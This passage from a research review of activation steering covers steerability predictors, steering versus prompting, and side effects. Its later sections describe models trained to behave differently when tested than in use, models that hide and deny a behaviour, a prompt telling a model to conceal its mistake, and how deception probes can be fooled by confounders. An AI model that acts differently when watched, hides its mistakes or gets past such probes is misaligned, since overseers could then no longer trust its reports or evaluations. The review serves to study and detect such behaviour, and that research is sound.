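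Steering adds (2, 0) in both cases. For the first behaviour, this moves a negative activation to within 0.2 of its positive counterpart. For the second, the activation ends up 4 away from its counterpart, which is twice the length of the steering vector. Steering should therefore be less reliable for the second behaviour.

Braun found this pattern across the 36 behaviours, where higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. But real activations agree much less than those of the first behaviour in the example. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, the mean cosine is the length of the vector divided by that length, so these ratios correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and less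 than 0.25.

Braun's second predictor measures how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. It projects every activation onto the line through the two means and compares the gap with the spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Here $\mu^\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the projected positions. Behaviours with a high $d'$ were also more steerable.

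The two predictors are correlated, but their predictions can differ. Suppose that all the negative activations in the example lie at the origin. For both behaviours, the positive activations then project to 2 and the negative ones to 0, so $d'$ is infinite. The behaviours differ only in their scatter at right angles to the steering direction, which $d'$ does not measure. If that scatter does not affect the model's later layers either, $d'$ should be the better predictor. An outsider could look for real behaviours on which the predictions differ and test which predictor is right.

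Braun also tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts. Some prompts included an instruction to show the behaviour, some included five examples of it, and some already contained the answer. The seven prompt types gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but none steered clearly better than the rest. This counts against the first predictor, because adding instructions or examples had raised the agreement between the differences without clearly improving steering. The agreement may have risen because the positive prompts all shared the same added text, which gave the differences a common component reflecting its wording. If so, agreement computed from such prompts would overstate how consistently the model represents the behaviour in ordinary questions.

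### A signal-to-noise ratio in six models

One model from 2023 is a narrow basis for a general rule. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several predictors on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and ran everything on one H100. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

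$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations. The trace, Tr, adds up the variances of all the entries. The ratio therefore compares the squared distance between the two means with the total scatter around them, in every direction. In the two-dimensional example, with the negative activations at the origin, it is 4/0.04 = 100 for the first behaviour and 4/16 = 0.25 for the second.

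The researchers computed the ratio for every dataset at every layer and compared it with the slope on unseen questions. The correlation was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 for the individual models. Directional agreement predicted the slope nearly as well. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers removed the average differences between layers, so it doesn't arise just because some layers have both cleaner activations and stronger steering for every behaviour. It was also 0.74 after they removed the average differences between datasets, but the rank correlation was then only 0.56, so the ratio is less reliable for ranking layers for a single behaviour.

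A model with 32 layers gives 1,216 pairs of dataset and layer, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, so these are far from 1,216 independent tests. If we count only the 38 datasets as independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.76 is about 0.58 to 0.87. A correlation of 0.76 is good enough for discarding unpromising behaviours early, but it leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained, so a high ratio does not guarantee that steering will work for a particular behaviour.

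To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations using a target direction they chose themselves, since nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model, if it has one. Each activation was a sum of the target direction and 20 to 120 others from a larger dictionary, to imitate superposition. The positive examples contained somewhat more of the target on average. The researchers computed a steering vector from 400 pairs and measured its cosine with the true direction. This cosine had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, while the amount of overlap between the dictionary's directions made almost no difference.

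The ratio may therefore predict steerability because it reflects how accurately the average recovers the behaviour's direction. But the simulation's design makes a high correlation likely. For any one dictionary setting, the researchers varied only the random seed and the gap between positive and negative examples, and a wider gap raises both the ratio and the accuracy. The simulation also contains no language model to steer, and it assumes a single true direction, which is doubtful for the behaviours that steer badly.

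### Information that does not help steering

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), Billa, who has no institutional affiliation, tested whether a concept can already be decoded at a given layer using the model's own output step. The test uses the logit lens, which takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into token scores. The measure, which needs no training, is the share of prompts for which the correct word gets the highest score.

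In five models, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering across 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. Some of this correlation comes from concepts whose score and steering effect are both close to zero. Among concepts that scored above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models and was at least 0.84 in the other three. The main experiments took about four hours on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

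Billa also trained ordinary linear probes, which identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates a few hundred examples. Braun saw something similar with linear discriminant analysis, which chooses a direction to separate two groups. It completely separated the activations even in Braun's example of a less steerable behaviour. Finding a separating direction therefore does little to help predict whether adding the difference of means will change the answer.

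Billa then described each failed prompt by five measurements and let a clustering algorithm sort the failures. It found four types.

| Failure type | Share of failures | Activations | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | On the negative side of the steering direction | The model does not encode the concept for this prompt |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Like those of successful prompts | The correct word was a near miss, ranked second to fifth |
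| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects | The layer is unstable, so try a neighbouring one |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Small changes have little effect, and the concept is weak | The model does not process the prompt |

The shares vary so widely because they come from only three families of concepts, all with one-word answers. It is unclear whether steering a behaviour such as flattery fails in the same ways. The interpretation of the most common type of failure is also open to doubt, because a prompt that calls for the opposite answer may start on the negative side too, even if the model knows the subject well. Anyone repeating the study should check separately whether the model can answer the prompt without steering. The second type limits any such diagnosis, since Billa's measurements could not distinguish those failures from successes.

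Other researchers have tried to predict whether steering will work on a single prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to do so before the model has finished its response, which would avoid generating failures in full. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) checks the answer afterwards, using an idea that Braun had suggested but not tested. The answer is passed through the unsteered model to see which side of the midpoint between the two means its activation falls on. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the result matched the outcome of steering for a preference for immediate rewards, where the training activations were well separated. Successes and failures overlapped for the desire to avoid being shut down, where the training activations were not well separated and the check was needed more.

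Such work needs a record of which prompts steered successfully. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) could not score one of its planned predictors without one. An outside contributor could help by publishing the slope for each question along with the averages.

### Does disagreement cause the failures?

All the evidence from real models that agreement or the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steerability is correlational. The two-dimensional example shows why it is hard to show causation. Steering uses only the average difference, so two training sets with the same average difference have the same effect on any given prompt. Disagreement among the training pairs can therefore only be a sign that the prompts to be steered also need different directions, and can't do any harm by itself.

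A contributor could test this one question at a time, using a behaviour with many anti-steerable questions. They would compute each test question's own difference, $\Delta_i$, and rescale it to the length of $v$. They would then steer each question three times, once with its own difference, once with the average vector, and once with another question's difference. If disagreement causes the failures, steering with a question's own difference should reverse most of them, while steering with another question's difference should not.

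A question's own difference also contains the difference between the letters "A" and "B", which could push the model towards the right letter regardless of the behaviour. Averaging the differences computed with the options in both orders should remove most of this effect, provided that the options are full statements and not just "Yes" and "No".

If the anti-steerable questions stay anti-steerable even when each is steered with its own difference, disagreement is probably not the cause, even if it predicts the failures well. If they become steerable, that would be weaker evidence that disagreement is the cause, because the difference might encode the particular answer and not the behaviour. The experiment needs only the scores of two tokens and no generated text, so a consumer GPU would be enough.

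### Do the predictors work for open-ended text?

Tan and colleagues chose multiple choice because open-ended text is hard to score objectively. They cited earlier findings that results in the two formats usually agree, and Bhattarai and Alhanai relied on the same assumption. But a multiple-choice answer depends on a single token, in the same format used to produce the vector. In a long response, the model has to keep up the behaviour over hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before.

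A contributor could start by computing the signal-to-noise ratio for 36 behaviours from the existing multiple-choice questions, then asking the model 50 open-ended questions about each behaviour at five steering strengths. A second model would score how strongly each response shows the behaviour, and the slope of that score would replace the slope of the logit difference. Generating the 9,000 responses would take about 14 hours on one H100 at the speed of the Emory study's sweep of Qwen3-8B. The second model should also rate whether the text is coherent, since strong steering can damage a model's other abilities.

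The baseline is the behaviour's score without steering, since a high score leaves little room for steering to raise it. Billa gives this explanation for one concept that steered poorly despite a good score on the logit lens. With 36 behaviours, a rank correlation below about 0.33 would be indistinguishable from chance and would count against the predictor. A higher correlation that disappeared after controlling for the unsteered score would also count against it.

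### Do they work for other steering methods?

The predictors of Braun and of Bhattarai and Alhanai come from tests of difference-of-means vectors. Braun suspects that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours whose activation differences point in many directions. If so, a more flexible method should help most with those behaviours. To test this, an outsider could train a small function that gives each activation its own shift and compare it with the fixed vector on unseen questions, keeping the average shift size the same. The comparison should include behaviours whose activation differences point in similar directions as well as those whose differences vary widely.

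If the low-agreement behaviours could then be steered as effectively as the others, agreement would not be a general predictor of steerability, and the result would support Braun's explanation of why fixed vectors fail. If the flexible method helped all behaviours equally, that would be evidence against the explanation.

One can also steer a model by adding the direction of a single sparse autoencoder latent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a latent's steerability is related to how closely the directions of other latents cluster around its own. How often latents are active together was not a reliable predictor. These measurements describe the autoencoder's dictionary rather than a set of contrastive pairs, so they don't test the predictors above.

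Billa expects that steering with the latents of a sparse autoencoder could work in layers where a small nonlinear network can recover the correct word but the logit lens cannot. Difference-of-means steering generally fails in these layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the network could recover the correct word for more than half of the prompts by layer 11 in three of five families of concepts, while the logit lens recovered none up to layer 15. Public autoencoders exist for this model, so an outsider could take one of these three families, pick the latents that best distinguish the target answer, and steer with them at a layer between 11 and 15. The prediction would be wrong if they raised the probability of the target word no more than randomly chosen latents applied at the same strength.

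## Does steering do anything a prompt cannot?

The baseline for a steering vector is a prompt, which takes one sentence to write, needs no access to the weights, and has no layer or strength to tune. If the prompt changes the target behaviour as much as the vector does and harms the model's other behaviour no more, the vector adds nothing as a means of control, though it may still help researchers understand the model's internals.

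Two large comparisons tested this objection on ordinary requests, and prompting did well in both. The case for steering is stronger when there is some reason a model might disregard instructions.

### One score for effect and damage

Wu, Arora and colleagues published the first large comparison, *AxBench*, in January 2025. It covers 500 concepts and sets activation steering against prompting and fine-tuning. Each method has to make a model bring a given concept into its answer to an instruction that may have nothing to do with it. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then gives the answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how clearly the concept appears ($C$), how closely the answer relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The combined score is their harmonic mean,

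$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero.

Suppose the instruction asks how to boil an egg and the concept is sailing. An answer that covers both clearly but reads awkwardly scores 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 1.5. A fluent essay on sailing that never mentions eggs scores 2, 0 and 2. Its plain average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is zero, so a method can't score well by steering so strongly that the model stops answering the question.

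Prompting beat the steering methods on this score, and simple baselines also beat sparse autoencoders. The judge's rating of any single answer is not very reliable. Five people each rated 30 steered answers, and their ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. Averages over thousands of answers can still be reliable if the judge doesn't favour the style of one method.

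Steering methods have improved since then. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scores to test 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open-weight chat models from Google. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-9B on English instructions, as changes from the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in combined score |
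|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that another model wrote for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Difference of means at one layer | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The difference of means, the standard steering vector, scored far below both prompts, but A-PSR beat them on the combined score. A-PSR learns a direction for each concept and a gate that varies the strength from token to token. It was built to imitate what a prompt does to the activations, and its training uses the same written prompts as the first row.

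A-PSR also needs more data. The results in the table come from 144 labelled examples per concept. In a separate test with only 24, it raised the combined score by 0.91, while the written prompt, which needs no examples, raised it by 1.06.

### Eleven kinds of damage

Steering can harm more than relevance and fluency, so Yang and colleagues built a wider suite, SteerScope, with eleven measures of damage. Besides those two, it covers general knowledge (the multiple-choice exam MMLU), language understanding, easy mathematics, adherence to exact formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

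For each measure $j$, let $x_j(\alpha)$ be the score at steering strength $\alpha$, with the sign arranged so that higher is better, and let $s_j$ be the width of its scale. The composite side effect is

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}.$$

At its best setting, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model and 1.20 on the smaller, with composite side-effect scores of 0.12 and 0.11. A side-effect score of 0.10 means an average loss equal to 10% of each scale.

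The researchers then plotted effect against damage for every method at every strength. No activation steering method produced both a larger effect and less damage than the written prompt on either model. Some steering methods produced larger effects than that prompt but did more damage, which a user who needs the larger effect may be willing to accept.

The choice of baseline prompt also matters. The fixed sentence in the table raised the concept score about as much as A-PSR did, but it reduced relevance far more. Someone who compared A-PSR only with that sentence might conclude that steering works better than prompting.

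Weighting the eleven measures equally is arbitrary, since few users care as much about formatting as about harmful requests. To see whether this decided the result, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every possible set was equally likely, 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger had no rival method that beat the written prompt on both effect and damage. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The weights therefore matter little to a user who cares about many measures, but someone who cares about only one or two, such as mathematics, has a modest chance of finding a steering method that suits them better.

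The choice of layer may also have put steering at a disadvantage, and reweighting can't correct for that. All the methods that act at a single layer used layer 20 in both models, which is about halfway up the larger model but 77% of the way up the smaller one. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the best layer for each of seven behaviours in four other models. In three of those models the choices fell between 35% and 52% of the depth, and in the fourth between 63% and 70%. Layer 20 may therefore be too late for a fair test of the difference of means in the smaller model. This objection does not apply to A-PSR, which acts at every layer.

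A more basic limitation is the choice of concepts. A user can name all of them, and nothing about them should make an ordinary model refuse, so prompting should work best on this kind of task.

### What else changes when a model is steered

The eleven measures show how much steering harms a model in general, but someone who steers a model to be more concise may want to know whether it will also admit uncertainty less often. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

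They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, about 50 per model. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, from coding questions to borderline harmful requests, and a judge model scored every response from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. Entry $M_{ij}$ in the resulting table of cross-effects is the slope of behaviour $j$'s score against the strength of vector $i$. Each table required about 128,000 responses.

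Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular vectors rather than from disturbing the model in general. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance, with responses becoming either longer and more explanatory or terser.

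The cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't predict side effects in general, although researchers often use it to check for them. They might compare a new vector with the one for refusal, and expect little interference if the two are nearly at right angles. But the cosine is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects across several versions. Raj found much the same in different models. Over 1,176 measurements, the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one behaviour on another,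 and its size was almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the side effects from unsteered text. They trained a linear probe $r_j$ to read the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from activations a few layers above the one where they steer. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation at the upper layer from the activation at the lower one. A vector $v_i$ added at the lower layer should then arrive at the upper one as roughly $W v_i$, and the forecast is

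$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j.$$

The forecast uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, so its prediction of how steering behaviour A affects behaviour B can differ from its prediction of how steering B affects A. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest forecasts, it got the direction of the effect right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking the sizes of the effects. The average effect of other vectors on the same behaviour predicted that ranking better, although calculating the average requires steering the model many times.

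A forecast that is wrong in about a quarter to a third of its most confident cases can help a developer choose which behaviours to test, but it can't replace the tests. Ong and colleagues measured only steering, so the comparison with prompting remains open. A model prompted to be thorough probably discloses more uncertainty too. Some of these effects may come from the behaviours themselves and would appear however a developer induced them.

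### How much capability steering costs

Whether a vector does serious damage can depend on the steering rule. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a system prompt that described a mistake it had made and told it to conceal the mistake. They then let the affected user ask about it. The model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty with this prompt and 93 with one that told it to report truthfully.

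They tried three ways of steering the model towards honesty despite the hostile prompt. The simplest adds the same vector at every token. The other two steer a token only when its projection $\rho$ on the honesty direction falls below a boundary $m$. One of them shifts the projection by $s-\rho$, to a fixed target $s$. The other shifts it by $2\alpha(m-\rho)$, in proportion to its distance below the boundary.

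| Steering rule | Honesty score | Loss on MMLU (unsteered: 82.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector everywhere | 75 | about 13 points |
| Move to a fixed target | 77 | about 16 points |
| Move in proportion to the shortfall | 62 | about 3 points |

The fixed-target rule did the most damage because the tokens of ordinary exam questions happened to lie near or just below the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target at 10 and a harmless token at −0.1. The fixed-target rule moves the token by 10.1, while the proportional rule, at the strength of 4 that the researchers used, moves it by 0.8. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed-target rule preserved the capabilities they tested, so the damage it does in one model doesn't reliably predict the damage in another. The proportional rule did less damage in Llama but also made the model less honest than the other two rules did.

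Raj approached the same trade-off by fixing the acceptable loss in advance. He steered seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, up and down in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each of the 56 combinations, he chose the strength with the largest effect whose estimated loss stayed within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. He counted the lower end of the confidence interval as the loss. He then froze the setting and tested it on new questions.

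With a one-point limit on capability loss, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength. Of the 24 that did, only 9 passed the second test, which required both a real effect and a loss within the limit. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 passed, and with a five-point limit, 43 of 56 did. The behavioural effects held up well on new questions, so most failures came from the loss of capability.

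The one-point result is partly an artefact of sample size. Suppose steering changes 6% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06/1500}$, or about 0.6 percentage points. The lower end of the interval is more than a point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges the problem, and an outsider could reduce it by using more questions.

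The damage outside the three protected benchmarks is harder to dismiss. At the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. Raj used only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings, but the average suggests that a vector can pass the benchmarks its user chose and still harm other abilities.

The vectors also transferred unevenly from multiple choice to free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, the flattery score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Adding the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, but so did subtracting it, which should have lowered the score.

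### Models with a reason to ignore the prompt

In the honesty experiment, a hostile prompt told the model to lie, and the vector made the model more honest without any change to that prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether prompting could do the same. Herbster and colleagues compared steering with the hostile prompt alone and with an honest prompt in its place. A defender who can't remove the hostile prompt could still add a reminder to each user message, asking the model to disclose every mistake. To show an advantage over prompting, steering would have to improve honesty more than that reminder does.

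Their test on AuditBench comes closer. AuditBench is a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then tries to discover the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, and in 83% to 91% with the honesty vector as an extra tool. It could ask questions either way, so the gain is evidence that steering revealed something that questions alone had not. But the gain depends heavily on the vector. With the honesty-steering tool in the original benchmark, the agent succeeded in only 35% to 39% of cases.

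Steering seems most likely to have an advantage over prompting in suppressing evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results are misleading. A tester could tell the model that it is now in real use, but real users hardly ever say this. A capable model that has noticed other signs of a test could reasonably disbelieve the claim, or even count it as a further sign. A steering vector changes the activations that, in effect, already hold the model's conclusion, without giving the model a claim to weigh against the evidence.

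Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against its internal representations of being tested. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, according to the system card (2025), a safety report that accompanies the model's release. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model's weights are closed.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026), Hua, Qin and colleagues ran a version that outsiders can repeat. Two of them were fellows of the MATS mentoring programme. They built a model organism so they would know how the model behaves when it believes it is in use. According to Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, they started from Llama Nemotron 49B and have released their code.

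The hidden behaviour was harmless. Python programmers can add type hints to their code, which are notes saying, for example, that a function takes a number and returns a number. The researchers wanted a model that writes type hints when it is tested and leaves them out in real use. They created it in two steps:

1. They continued the model's pretraining on documents that described it as behaving this way. Other documents said that the model can recognise a certain cue, which always means a test. The cue was any context related to "Wood Labs".
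2. They then used expert iteration, in which a model produces many answers and trains on those that show the desired behaviour, here type hints in test settings.

The resulting model wrote type hints more often in tests than in use. In a short post about the study, de la Fuente says the researchers also trained the model to keep up its test behaviour when the cue was present and the user said something like "you're deployed now", because a highly capable model presumably wouldn't believe that. Steering still made the model behave as it did in use, despite the cue.

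The steering vector came from the original model, before any of this training. That model had not learned to connect tests with type hints, so the vector is unlikely to work simply by containing a direction for leaving out type hints.

This is good evidence that a vector can succeed where a particular prompt fails. But the researchers had trained the model to ignore that kind of prompt, so the prompt failed by design. We can't tell from the study how often ordinary models disbelieve such a statement. A model that became suspicious of tests during normal training may represent them differently from one that learned about them from documents.

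### Did steering reveal the behaviour or cause it?

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour may have risen from 0% to 8% because the model behaves badly in 8% of such situations when it treats them as real, or because the vector itself caused some of the bad behaviour. A rate of 0% can only go up, so any disturbance that makes the model less careful will look like evidence for the first explanation.

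The results on side effects make the second explanation plausible. If steering one behaviour typically changes more than twenty others, a vector that suppresses the model's recognition of tests could also weaken refusals. A low cosine similarity between that vector and the refusal direction would not rule this out, since Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal.

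Random vectors of the same length are the simplest control. If they raised the rate to 3%, an experimenter would need about 325 runs with each kind of vector to have an 80% chance of telling 3% from 8%. But random vectors control only for disturbance in general, so they don't show whether this vector has a side effect of its own.

A model organism allows a more specific check, because the experimenter can also steer the model in settings it already treats as real use. If the vector only removes the model's recognition of a test, steering should not change its behavior in those settings. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern.

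| Responses with type hints | In a test | In apparent use |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80% | 20% |
| Vector that removes only the recognition of a test | 20% | 20% |
| Vector that suppresses type hints in general | 20% | 5% |

Both vectors look equally successful to somebody who examines only the tests.

For an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer in advance. A developer could compare harmless habits that are easy to measure in both tests and real use, such as the length of answers or the share that contain a warning. If steering makes the model's test answers more like its answers to real users on similar subjects, it is more likely to be reproducing real use. If it makes them less alike, there is little reason to trust the 8%. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because a vector could reproduce harmless habits and still distort rare, harmful ones.

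An outsider would have to replay old messages from the public WildChat conversations instead, and a model might recognise those as a test too.

### Comparisons an outsider could run

**Side effects at equal strength.** The side effects in the 67-behaviour study might come from the behaviours themselves and not from steering. To test this, a contributor could measure the same effects for prompts. They would pick ten behaviours, write a good prompt for each, and adjust each steering vector until it changed the target behaviour as much as the prompt did. Ten prompted models, ten steered models and the unmodified model would produce 8,064 responses if each answered 96 test prompts four times. Generating these would take about 13 hours on one H100 at the speed of the Emory study, plus the time to find the right strengths. Scoring every response on all 67 behaviours would take about 540,000 judgements,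 so a first attempt might score only 15 behaviours, which would take about 121,000.

If the prompts had side effects of the same size and direction, there would be little reason to attribute them to steering. Smaller side effects from the prompts would mean that the vectors have a drawback nobody has yet measured directly.

Yang and colleagues argue that steering remains useful because its strength is adjustable, but they tested each prompt at only one strength. Prompts can also ask for more or less of a concept. An outsider could write five prompts for each concept, from "mention it once in passing" to "bring it into every sentence", and plot effect against damage for these prompts and for five steering strengths. If, at every level of effect, the prompts did no more damage than steering, adjustable strength would not be an advantage of steering. The SteerScope code is public, and Gemma-2-2B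 fits on a consumer GPU. The same project could repeat the difference-of-means method at layers between 9 and 14 to find out whether layer 20 was too late in this model.

For evaluation awareness, a fair comparison for a steering vector is the best test a person can write. Adding a sentence such as "you're deployed now" to an existing test is a weak substitute. A contributor could use the model organism of Hua and colleagues, which has 49 billion parameters and needs two H100s, or train a smaller one with the same method. They would then compare five conditions: the original test, the test with that sentence added, a version rewritten to look like real use by a second person who doesn't know the cue, the original test with the steering vector, and the original test with random vectors. They would also try the steering and random vectors in settings that the model takes for real use.

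If the rewritten test revealed the hidden behaviour as well as steering did, testers would do better to work on realistic tests, which can also be used on closed models. If steering revealed the behaviour when the rewritten test did not, and changed nothing in the settings that already looked real, it would have done something the prompts in the experiment could not.

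## Do deception probes detect deception?

A deception probe looks for signs of deception in a model's activations while the model answers. This assumes that the model computes something different when it deceives. A convincing lie can look like an honest answer, so a reliable probe could catch deception that nobody would find in the text. Several probes have scored well since 2025, but some researchers doubt that the examples used to score them contain real deception, and others have found that the probes respond to something simpler.

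### A recall of 96%, or of 73%

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described several such probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Later studies replicated one of them, which was trained on true scientific facts. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers trained a logistic classifier on the activations from the statement to predict which instruction came before it. They left out the last few words, so the text did not yet show whether the sentence would end truthfully.

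The score of a response with $T$ tokens is the probe's average output,

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top h_t,$$

and the probe flags the response if $s$ exceeds a threshold that only 1% of ordinary honest responses exceed. One test used short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive. In another, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it may not use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

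Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of the deceptive responses at this threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the original paper and its code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled over all the honest responses, but the probe judges a response by its average token score. With a threshold based on averages, the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play scenes fell to 73.2%.

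The two thresholds can differ because pooling gives long responses more weight. Suppose 98 honest responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have 5 tokens each, all scoring 1. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score above 0, so the pooled threshold is 0. But two of the 100 responses average above 0, which is twice the intended rate of false alarms. Something similar may have happened here, since the correction lowered recall, so it must have raised the threshold.

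The replications also differ in which tokens they used to train the probe. Cooney and colleagues used the last five tokens of each shortened statement. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used all the tokens except the final five, so the two groups did not test quite the same probe.

### What else the probe could have learned

The training pairs differ only in the instruction, so the probe can separate them using any effect of the instruction, not just deception. It might respond to the word "dishonest", to any conversation about lying, or to the model playing a role. One easy check is to run the probe on honest answers given under a prompt that mentions lying, such as "never lie to a customer". If the probe flags them, it is responding at least partly to the topic.

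von Klinski and colleagues ran more systematic checks on eight earlier kinds of probe, including three from Goldowsky-Dill's group. They had three open models answer yes-or-no questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, whose beliefs contradict the facts. They kept 8,916 responses. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that the probe has every pair the wrong way round.

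Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed its own prompt. But in this setup, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so the prompt alone is enough to predict the label. The researchers therefore also put both the true and false answers after the character's prompt.

They built further tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one. In the compliance test, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with the incorrect "[11]". The table shows some results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two probes are Goldowsky-Dill's, and the last is the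 new probe from von Klinski and colleagues.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenes with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
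| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Facts, including correct answers that break an instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 0.17 means that the first probe usually rates the correct sum in the wrong brackets as the more deceptive answer. Its training pairs may explain this. They contain only true statements, so the text after the dishonest instruction is starting to disobey it, and the probe could have learned to score disobedience as deception. The test shows that disobedience can affect the score more than falsehood does. It doesn't show that the probe misses real lies, because neither sum deceives anyone.

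The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, with the correct answers still labelled as true. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as its makers acknowledge. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because none of them were in its training data. There are probably other confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the confounder tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

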